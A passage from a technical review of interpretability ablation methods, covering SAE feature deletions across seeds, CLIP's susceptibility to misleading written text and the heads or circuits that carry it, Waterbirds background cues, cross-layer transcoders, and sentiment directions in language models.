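Inpainting could also cause a drop by leaving visible flaws. Russo and colleagues used a standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, to compare the statistics of the original and edited images, and found very small differences (0.76 and 1.20 on two data sets). This makes widespread damage unlikely, but the measure compares whole collections of images and could miss a bad edit in one of them. Even a natural-looking fill can contain evidence for another class.

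Removing pixels affects every feature that the network computes from them, so a concept being split between features is not a problem. But it cannot separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. Painting over a blue jay's wing removes its shape along with its colour, while suppressing the "blue feathers" feature targets only the colour. A large drop after inpainting shows that the network depends on something in the region, and deleting features can help identify it.

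### Repeating a deletion with another autoencoder

Sharma's eight features all come from one SAE. A second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random starting point, would learn somewhat different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether deleting corresponding features from two such SAEs has the same effect.

Li trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of network, layer and number of features. He paired the features of every two SAEs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall, then deleted each feature and its partner separately. If δ is the change in the network's output from deleting the feature and δ′ is the change from deleting its partner, the error is

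error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with both sums over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. A partner whose deletion has the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners among the features or paired features with those of an SAE whose directions stayed random. A good share of the deletions therefore reflect something about the network and not just one training run, but the share varies widely. It was highest, at 70%, for an SAE with 3,072 features. It was about 41% for a larger SAE on the same layer, with 6,144 features, that Li had used to develop the test. Sharma's SAE has 8,192 features, so we can't safely assume that his results would repeat.

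Two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image, so similar directions alone don't make them the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that similarity in direction is independent of similarity in where features are active. Features with identical directions can never be active together, while perpendicular ones can always be active together.

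Li's formula for the error at the layer where the deletion takes place combines both:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the patterns of activity, and r is the ratio of the features' overall strengths. Two features with the same direction and strength but ρ = 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass.

This formula wrongly predicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the features' directions and the weights that activate them. The formula also takes less compute because it does not require running the later layers. It cannot completely replace running them, though, since one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used before.

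Splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each deletion with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. In the setting with the highest pass rate, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Among the poorly matched pairs, at most 11 passed in any setting. If the second SAE had only split these features, a combination should have recovered many more of them.

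Li measured changes in the networks' general-purpose output, not in class logits. The equivalent test for Sharma's study would be to find the partners of his eight features in a second SAE, delete them and compare the changes in all 70 logits.

### Choosing which features to delete

Sharma chose his features by how active they were and what they seemed to show. Neither criterion shows how much a deletion will change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined this problem in four language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* When they gave one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, the start of a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey, it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature a standard method ranked first barely changed that probability. Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this second deletion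 altered the activations only a quarter as much.

Rankings of this kind are based on how closely a feature's activity tracks the output. Suppose a network stores the same number twice and uses only the second copy. The first copy will predict the output as well as the second does, but changing it will not affect the output.

Guo and colleagues instead estimate the effect from the gradient of the output:

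estimated effect = average of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the change that the deletion makes to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to them. For single deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from linear probes were right in 17–35%.

The probes did so badly partly because they read only the last position of the prompt, while the deletions covered every position except the first. Many features were never active at the last position, so the probes predicted no change for them, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

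On new prompts, deleting groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than deleting groups chosen by correlation or probe weights, in every combination of model and task. The gradient method did better than the ranking method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

Gradient estimates should be especially accurate in Sharma's classifier because little computation follows the deletion. One could use them to rank all 8,192 features by their effect on the margin for every test photograph. This would show whether his eight features are typical and whether any single feature comes close to changing a prediction.

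## Written words that mislead CLIP

Removing a concept can also correct a prediction. If someone tapes a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP may label the apple an iPod. If the written word caused the mistake, removing the network's response to text should restore the right answer. Researchers have tried this by removing units, attention heads and the information that passes between components.

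### How CLIP scores an image against text labels

CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of an apple". The logit for class c depends on how closely the photograph's embedding h points in the same direction as the text's embedding t_c:

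z_c = s × (h · t_c) / (‖h‖ ‖t_c‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which lies between −1 and 1, and s is a scale that CLIP learned during training. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes this calculation as a linear classifier with no constant term, whose weights come from the text network. CLIP's logits therefore work like those of any classifier, except that the researcher chooses the classes by writing labels.

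The training procedure capped s at 100, the value that *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses in its version of the formula. At that scale, a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity becomes a difference of 1 in the logits. Suppose a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod". The logits are 28 and 20, and the probability of "apple" is above 0.999. If a note with "iPod" on it changes the similarities to 0.25 and 0.27, the logits become 25 and 27, and the probability of "iPod" is 0.88.

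The apple's logit falls in this example even though the apple is still in full view. This can happen because the formula divides by the length of h. If the word adds something to h that is unrelated to apples, h gets longer and its similarity to "apple" drops. So a lower logit for the object doesn't mean that CLIP has stopped detecting it. "iPod" ranks first because the word also adds to the "iPod" logit. The division alone couldn't change the ranking, since it scales every logit by the same factor.

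CLIP's training data encourage it to use text in this way. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the confusion arises because products and signs often carry the name of the thing they belong to. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), about half of the images in LAION-2B, a popular collection of captioned images, contain text, and about 30% of the words in the captions also appear in the images. A network trained to match such images with their captions can often do so by reading the text in the image.

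Some of CLIP's units respond to both an object and its name. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, found one that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and used this to make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. Deleting the unit would also remove evidence for real piggy banks. Text can be removed cleanly only if some part of the network processes writing separately from objects. There is evidence that one does. When Materzyńska and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of random letter strings, it picked out the matching string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, which it can't have done by recognising what the strings mean.

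The problem extends beyond early versions of CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

### The traffic-light test

Rajaram and colleagues tested CLIP on red and green traffic lights. They used ordinary photographs of the lights, ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written over them, and misleading images in which the text named the wrong colour for the light. They used 50 images to find the circuit that detects text and 100 to test the effect of removing it.

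They found the circuit with Cross-Layer Attribution, the same search they used for tabbies, and removed it by circuit pruning, which sets its units to zero. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes. Pruning 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised accuracy on the misleading images from 3% to 87%.

Corrected predictions are better evidence than spoiled ones, because damaging a network often spoils predictions but rarely corrects them. Guessing between red and green would give 50%, so a score of 3% means that CLIP predicted the written colour almost every time. If pruning had only damaged the network, accuracy would have moved toward 50%. To reach 87% after pruning, CLIP must have used the colour of the light, which it had already detected before pruning, when the word outweighed it.

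The written colour is always wrong in these images, so a network could also score well by treating the word "red" as evidence for green. Zeroing the text units could have this effect if their normal activity is above zero when there is no text. High accuracy on lights with no text and on lights with the correct colour written on them would rule this out, but Rajaram and colleagues report accuracy only on the misleading images.

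The 87% may also be slightly too high if they chose the best layer and circuit size on the same 100 images. The text was always about traffic lights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pruned network would still mistake an apple for an iPod.

### Removing the attention heads that carry text

Materzyńska and colleagues removed text from the final embedding instead. They trained a projection to preserve information about objects and discard information about spelling, reducing CLIP's embedding from 512 dimensions to 256. On photographs with an English word added, CLIP could match 63% to the added word before the projection and only 0.2% after it.

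With the projection, the added text still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 50.4% to 40.6%, compared with a drop from 56.7% to 33.0% without the projection. The remaining drop may have occurred because the text covered part of the object, or because it displaced information about the object in earlier layers, which a projection at the end cannot restore.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier in the network. They study versions of CLIP whose image network is a vision transformer. These networks have a position for each patch of the image and an extra one, the class token, whose final value becomes the image's embedding. A word in the image can therefore affect the logits only if attention heads move information about it from the patches to the class token.

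Linear probes on the class token could barely identify the written word in the early layers. Their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. Hufe and colleagues then chose which heads to remove:

1. Write text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, measure what share of the class token's attention to the patches falls on the text.
2. Starting with the highest share, set the head's contribution to the class token to zero. Keep this change only if it improves accuracy on images with misleading words.
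3. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

In ViT-B, the smallest model, this selected 8 of 144 heads. Hufe and colleagues also tried blurring the text in the picture itself, after finding it with text-recognition software. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images and intervention | ViT-B | ViT-G |
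|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 74.4% | 83.2% |
| Misleading text added | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Text added, heads removed | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Text added, then blurred | 68.5% | 79.6% |

In ViT-B, removing eight heads restored 92% as much accuracy as blurring the text did. In ViT-G the figure was 67%, and three other models fell in between. In Sharma's aircraft classifier, deleting a feature had only a tiny fraction of the effect of blurring. Much of the text's influence on CLIP passes through a few heads, which makes it far easier to remove than the influence of landing gear on the aircraft classifier.

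The selection guarantees some improvement on similar images, because it keeps only removals that help. Results on other kinds of text are therefore more convincing. The heads were chosen with computer-generated text, but removing them also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of images with words on sticky notes. Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure for a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions. On one data set, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

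They also adjusted the heads gradually. When a head directs the class token's attention to the class token itself, it brings in nothing from the patches. The misleading text became less effective as they forced more attention onto the class token, and more effective when they forced attention onto the patches. Because the effect followed the intervention in both directions, it is hard to explain as general damage.

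As expected, removing the heads also made CLIP worse at reading. ViT-B's accuracy at recognising printed words fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The drop confirms that the heads carry information about text, but the remaining accuracy shows that removing them did not eliminate all of that information from the model.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that an attention weight shows which patches a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them, so they choose heads by the features in their output. On a new set of images with misleading text, their best method raised average accuracy over five CLIP models from 57.7% to 76.7%, compared with 71.4% for Dyslexify. They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong. For one way of choosing heads, this reduced the drop in accuracy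 on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points and kept nearly all of the benefit.

Dyslexify is local to one position, since it removes text only from what the heads write to the class token. The patches still contain information about the word, and many chatbots that accept images use the patches directly. For such models, Liu, Ye and colleagues set the chosen heads' entire output to zero (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, 2026). The models then answered questions more accurately about images containing misleading text.

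### Vi-CD: searching for connections

Żukowska and colleagues test connections one at a time with a method called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). It treats what an attention head or MLP block adds to the residual stream as a separate edge to each later component, so it can change what component u sends to component v without changing what u sends anywhere else. All the heads in a layer share one input to reduce the number of edges.

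The search needs pairs of images that differ only in the property under study. For misleading text, the original image contains the text and the altered image is the same picture without it. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the network on both images and save what every component sends.
2. Replace the value on one edge with its value from the altered image.
3. If this barely changes the target logit difference, a measure based on the score of the class under study, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the edge and keep it in the circuit.
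4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next edge.

Żukowska and colleagues test the circuits for ordinary classes in isolation, keeping the original values on the circuit's edges and using values from the altered image everywhere else. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognised their class almost perfectly. The best rival method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. However, the test images all belong to the circuit's own class, so a circuit could score well by favouring that class on every image.

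Steering is a removal experiment, and it does not require deleting the edges. For each component j in the text circuit, Żukowska and colleagues scale its activity to length 1 and average the difference between images with and without text. This gives a direction v_j for every position in the image. When the network processes a new image, they change the component's activity h at each position to

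h′ = h − α × max(0, c) × v_j, where c = (h · v_j) / ‖v_j‖²

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along v_j. A larger α pushes the activity in the opposite direction. If h already points away from v_j, c is negative and h doesn't change.

They applied this to CLIP using 13 written words that often mislead it. Attack success is the share of images that CLIP labels with the written word.

| Measure | Large text | Many small texts | Text in the border |
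|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy with misleading text | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy without text | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength that cut attack success by 90%, so the low success rates partly reflect that choice. The drop in accuracy on images without text is more informative. It was only 1.2 points when steering against large text, but 7.2 points when steering against text in the border. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the border being a more intrusive change to the image. The steering direction captures every average difference between the paired images, so it probably includes the border's appearance as well as the words.

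With large text, steering lowered attack success by 36.3 points but raised accuracy by only 15.3, so many of the images that CLIP stopped labelling with the written word still got a wrong label. Some of these errors are expected, because CLIP labelled only 57.0% of the images correctly even without text. The text had lowered accuracy by 22.3 points, and steering restored about two thirds of that loss. For text in the border, it restored slightly less than half.

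Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce attack success until accuracy had fallen heavily. Steering random edges had more effect in another experiment, which inserted words for weapons into captions. CLIP wrongly matched 11.7% of harmless images with the altered captions. Steering a weapon circuit lowered this to about 5%, while steering random edges lowered it to about 9%.

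Steering only the edges into early layers reduced attack success, which seems to conflict with the late rise in Hufe and colleagues' probes. But the probes examined only the class token, while steering acts at every position, so the network may well process the word at the patches in early layers before later heads copy it to the class token.

### Circuits that differ between runs

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different set of 128 images each time. Two circuits for the same class usually had an intersection over union (Jaccard similarity) between 0.6 and 0.8, which for circuits of 100 edges each means sharing about 75 to 89 edges. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs, and edges from attention heads varied the most. Using more images made the circuits more consistent.

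Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to real redundancy in the network. If two edges carry the same information, the search can discard whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences between image sets can change which edge the search keeps.

Deleting the circuit found in one run may therefore leave the concept intact, like deleting only one of two cat detectors. Deleting every edge that appears in any run would be a safer test, but it would also remove more unrelated information.

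### How the altered image limits the search

For class circuits, the altered image lacks the object but keeps the background. An edge that carries only background information has the same value in both images. Replacing that value changes nothing, so the search leaves the edge out.

Suppose the "wolf" logit for a photograph is 7, with 4 from the ears and 3 from the snow. The altered image has no ears, but its snow still contributes 3. Replacing the edge that carries the ears lowers the logit to 3, so the search keeps that edge. Replacing the edge that carries the snow leaves the logit at 7, so the search discards it. In the isolation test, the discarded edge still carries the snow's contribution from the altered image, so the logit is again 7. The circuit passes perfectly with only the edge for the ears, even though the snow supplies almost half of the logit.

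Żukowska and colleagues present this as a benefit, because it focuses the circuit on the object. It also means their class circuits cannot show whether a network relies on the background. A researcher using the same search to test that would have to keep the wolf and replace the snow.

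## Background cues in vision transformers

The Waterbirds data set places photographed birds on new backgrounds of water or land, and a classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) explains that the background matches the bird in most training images. A network that relies on the background can therefore do well on average, but it fails on waterbirds over land.

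*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses Waterbirds to test a method that finds background concepts automatically and removes them. The method builds one graph of concepts for the whole model and another for each image.

### Why all four groups matter

With two classes, the network predicts "waterbird" when the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit is positive. In a made-up network, this difference is the sum of two effects. The bird moves it by 2 toward the correct class, and the background moves it by 3 toward the class it usually accompanies.

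| Waterbird logit minus landbird logit | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 5 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Background removed | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 added on every image | 7 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The intact network gets both mismatched groups wrong, and removing the background corrects both. Adding 2 on every image only makes the network favour "waterbird", which corrects waterbirds on land but worsens the error on landbirds over water. Someone who tested only the two land groups would see perfect accuracy with either change.

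### Removing CLIP's location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues had already removed background information from CLIP in 2023 by averaging out attention heads. They wrote the image embedding as a sum with one term for each combination of layer, head and image position, plus the direct contributions of the MLP blocks and the initial class token. Summing a head's terms over all positions gives that head's contribution. Most of the direct contributions that matter come from the last four attention layers.

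Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so sentences can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 general image descriptions from ChatGPT and labelled each head as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every description's embedding with the head's output on many images, and choose the description whose product varies most from image to image.
2. Remove that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions.
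3. Repeat until the head has enough descriptions.

One head's top descriptions were all shapes, such as an arch, a triangle and an oval, while another's were places, such as a park, a home interior and a subway station. With 60 descriptions per head and all other contributions replaced by their averages, the ViT-L version of CLIP had an ImageNet accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact network.

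Gandelsman and colleagues then manually selected the heads for locations and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on landbirds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on waterbirds over land. It changed by at most one point on the two groups with matching backgrounds. Shifting predictions toward one class could not have improved accuracy on both mismatched groups, so the heads carried background information that CLIP was using.

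As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials. The best trial raised accuracy on the worst group to 57.7%, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to location. In the larger ViT-H, removing the location heads raised accuracy on the worst group only from 37.2% to 43.3%. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by 7.5 points while accuracy on both landbird groups rose, which suggests the removal also shifted answers toward "landbird".

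*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a similar removal of components in six networks. In all six, accuracy improved on both mismatched groups but stayed the same or fell on the matched groups. Accuracy on the matched groups fell most in CLIP, by 9 and 11 points.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Chen and colleagues look for concepts in the MLP blocks instead of the attention heads. Their tool is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to study language models. An SAE rebuilds the same activity that it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, also by means of a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from layer 3 can help to predict the MLP output of layer 3 and of every later layer:

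z_l = φ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_1→l z_1 + D_2→l z_2 + … + D_l→l z_l

Here x_l is the input to the MLP block in layer l, E_l is that layer's encoder, and z_l is the list of feature strengths. The function φ sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. D_k→l contains the directions that the features of layer k add to the prediction for layer l. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. Chen and colleagues chose 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at a time.

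This design simplifies the graph when a network strengthens the same concept over several layers. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaced those seven with features in layer 1 only.

### One graph for the whole model

In the whole-model graph, each node is a feature and each connection has a weight. The weight from feature s to a later feature t is

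w(s→t) = (sum of the directions that s adds in the layers before t) · e_t

where e_t is the direction that t's encoder responds to. If s adds activity along that direction, the weight is positive. The calculation uses only the transcoder's trained weights, so it requires no images. Chen and colleagues call this graph "global" because it is independent of the input. The word does not mean here that anyone has removed a concept from every layer or position.

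These raw weights can be misleading because thousands of features share the same residual stream. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games.

Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together:

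ŵ(s→t) = (share of cases in which s and t are both active) × w(s→t)

A weight of 4 between features active together in 0.1% of cases becomes 0.004, while a weight of 0.5 between features active together in 10% of cases becomes 0.05. The corrected graph is still the same for every image, but it now depends on the images used for counting.

Ameisen and colleagues used a similar correction and found that it removes interference but also ranks some connections with extremely small raw weights as strong, only because their features are often active together. The correction also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that effectively suppresses another may rarely be active at the same time as it.

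The full graph is too large to read, so Chen and colleagues extract a smaller one for each class. They start with the last-layer features that are most active on images of the class, then work backwards, repeatedly adding the earlier features with the strongest connections to those already chosen.

### Removing ten concepts from 50 classes

Chen and colleagues tested whether the graph reflects what the networks use by averaging out the ten most important earlier concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes. They did this in CLIP, DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels) and a transformer trained on labelled images. They also ranked concepts by raw weight alone and by joint activity alone.

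| Network | Intact | Top ten by corrected weight removed | Top ten by raw weight removed | Top ten by joint activity removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Removing concepts by joint activity is a useful control, since concepts that are often active with a class's features could matter simply because they are common. Removing the most common ones did much less damage than removing those with the highest corrected weights, so each part of the formula seems to contribute something.

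CLIP's accuracy rose by 0.06 after random removal. If the test used all 50 validation images for each class, the sampling error would be only about 0.01, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the rise. The removal must have changed something else that affects accuracy.

The rise could come from the transcoder's prediction error. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLP outputs in CLIP with a transcoder's predictions, without removing anything. Accuracy rose in some settings, but by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Their transcoders differ from Chen and colleagues', but a similar gain would explain only a small part of the rise. Running Chen and colleagues' transcoder without removing anything, as Sharma did with his SAE, would show how much of the rise comes from prediction error.

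Mean ablation is another possible cause, because it weakly activates features that were inactive, which could lower the logits of competing classes by chance. The full list of logits would show whether the correct class's logit rose or those of competing classes fell.

CLIP's fall to 0.22 is far too large for such side effects to explain, but small differences are harder to interpret. Removing DINO's concepts by joint activity lowered accuracy by 0.04, less than the change that random removal caused in CLIP. Repeating the random removal many times would show how large a difference has to be to distinguish it from chance.

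The ten concepts may also be useful for many classes. "Fur texture" would probably rank highly for dozens of animals, and removing it would lower accuracy on all of them. Chen and colleagues give one average accuracy per network, which does not show how much of the loss is in the chosen class and how much is in the others.

### Searching for suspect cues

Chen and colleagues also use the whole-model graph to look for cues that a network should not rely on. For each class, they choose a late feature that strongly influences the class logit. For every earlier concept, they compare the weight of its connection to that feature with how often the two appear in the same images of the class. They use images from three collections to reduce the effect of any one collection's peculiarities.

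Wheels should have a high weight for "freight car" and appear in most photographs of freight cars. A concept that appears often but has a low weight probably doesn't help distinguish the class from others. Chen and colleagues flag concepts that the network relies on (high weight) even though most members of the class lack them (low co-occurrence). In a supervised transformer, they flagged graffiti for freight cars and a bird feeder for hummingbirds, both of which *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) had already identified.

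The rule could wrongly flag a genuine feature that is visible in only a few photographs, such as the open door of a freight car, and it could miss a misleading cue that appears in nearly every photograph. For example, freight cars usually stand on rails, so a network that relied on rails would appear to be using a proper feature of the class. Combining three collections does not help if all of them show freight cars on rails.

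Interference can also produce a high raw weight between features that are rarely active together, so a flagged cue needs an ablation test. Kim, Kim and colleagues ran one for graffiti in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They used SAEs to trace a supervised transformer's freight-car feature back to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. For freight cars and six other classes, they picked one misleading feature by hand and removed it.

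They then compared each class's scores on real members of the class with its scores on images that showed only the misleading cue. Removing the features raised the average chance that a real member scored higher than a cue-only image from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). A method that analyses the whole training set for each class reached 0.917. The improvement is good evidence that the networks were using the removed features, although the average does not show how much of it came from graffiti.

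### Removing the background from Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues use the graph for each image. The strength of a connection in this graph is

A(s→t) = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two features on that image. They add up the values for the same pair of features over all positions, then keep the features that contribute most to the logits and the strongest connections between them. For a photograph of a school bus, the graph runs from colours and textures through wheels and windows to "school bus".

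They tested each graph by averaging out every feature outside it and measuring the share of the class logit that the graph recovered. A score of 0 is the result with all features averaged out, and 1 is the result with all intact. In CLIP, transcoder graphs scored 24.4% higher on average than graphs from SAEs with the same number of features.

The Waterbirds classifier was a linear probe on the last layer of a small CLIP model. Chen and colleagues chose what to remove in three steps:

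1. Find the circuit for training images with a water background and the circuit for those with a land background.
2. Keep the features that appear in both circuits, on the assumption that these identify the bird.
3. Average out the features that appear in only one, on the assumption that these represent the background.

The features can come from any layer, and each one represents a concept at all positions, so this method is close to a global ablation. Unlike removing location heads, it does not require a person to choose the concepts.

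| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Standard SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder raised accuracy on waterbirds over land by 23 points and lowered it on landbirds over land by 3. The two SAEs used the same selection rule, so their smaller gains suggest that the transcoder found more useful features.

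Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite CLIP's final embedding as a sum of a few words and two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 15,000. To remove the land background, they deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Deleting these terms leaves the evidence for water in place. In the made-up network above, removing only the land's contribution would correct waterbirds on land but leave landbirds on water at 1, which is still wrong.

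The random baseline removed the same number of concepts, chosen from the highly active ones, which makes it stricter than choosing from all features. It moved answers for images with land backgrounds strongly toward "landbird", so general damage is unlikely to explain the transcoder's gain. But it also shows that removing concepts can push this classifier toward one answer.

The transcoder may have shifted predictions toward "waterbird" in general rather than removing the background cue. Chen and colleagues report results only for birds on land backgrounds, where such a shift would also produce a large gain on waterbirds and a small loss on landbirds. Accuracy on landbirds over water would distinguish the two explanations, because it should rise if the transcoder removed the background cue and fall if it favoured "waterbird". Gandelsman and colleagues' results are more convincing in this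 respect because they include all four combinations of bird and background.

The selection rule may also remove information about the birds. Most training images with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit, and the rule would treat it as background. Building the circuits from equal numbers of each bird on each background would reduce this risk.

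### What the transcoder leaves out

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mainly capture the MLP blocks and reflect attention only indirectly. They add that people still have to interpret the concepts and that the whole-model graph does not fully capture causal relations.

The weak coverage of attention matters especially for background cues. Scenery, like a written word, can affect CLIP's answer only if attention heads carry information about it to the class token. The formula for w(s→t) includes only the direct route through the residual stream at one position, so it omits the head through which a water feature on the patches may strongly affect a waterbird feature at the class token.

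The transcoder is also less accurate on the patches. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced every MLP output at the class token, CLIP's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed at about 80%. When they replaced the outputs at all positions, using the same kind of features as Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell to 71.6%. Small errors in early layers accumulate as later layers process them.

A transcoder can predict the outputs correctly but misrepresent how the network produces them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. Using an already active feature to write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas representing the intermediate step requires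 another active feature. In a bird classifier, the graph might connect "blue surface" directly to "waterbird" and omit an intermediate "lake" feature. A researcher who used the graph to choose what to remove would then leave "lake" in place.

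## Sentiment and gender in language-model classifiers

A language model can classify a text without having a separate classifier at the end. The researcher adds a cue such as "Review Sentiment:" after the text and compares the logits of two possible next words:

logit difference = z_positive − z_negative

The review counts as positive if the difference is above zero. Another word may be more probable than both, but it does not affect the comparison.

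### Removing a direction

Suppose that the model represents sentiment as a direction v in its activity h, where v has length 1. To delete it, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and a positive review gives h = (2, 1). Then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A negative review with h = (−0.4, −2.2) has v · h = −2, and its h′ is also (0.8, −0.6). The two reviews differed only along v, so the rest of the model can no longer distinguish them.

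If the logit difference is h · (1, 0.5), then before the deletion it is 2.5 for the positive review and −1.5 for the negative one. After the deletion it is 0.5 for both. The model then classifies both reviews as positive, so its accuracy on the pair falls from 100% to 50%.

As with a single unit, zero is neutral only if typical texts have values near it. If reviews ranged along v from 3 for the most negative to 7 for the most positive, deleting v would set every review's value to 0 and push every answer toward "negative".

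### A sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open language models. They generated short film reviews that each contained a positive adjective and verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or a negative pair. They recorded the activity at the adjective and computed a direction in five ways. Four use only the activity. The simplest subtracts the average for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, and another uses the weights of a linear probe. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), swaps the value along v between a positive and a negative review and adjusts v so that the swap changes the logit difference as much as possible.

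In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosine between any two of the five directions was at least 0.73, while none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. But the directions had very different effects when Tigges and colleagues swapped the value along each one between pairs of real review phrases with opposite sentiment, at one layer of a Pythia model. The DAS direction reversed 53.5% of the predictions, the other four reversed 12–17%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. Deleting one of the weaker directions could therefore greatly understate how much the model relies on sentiment.

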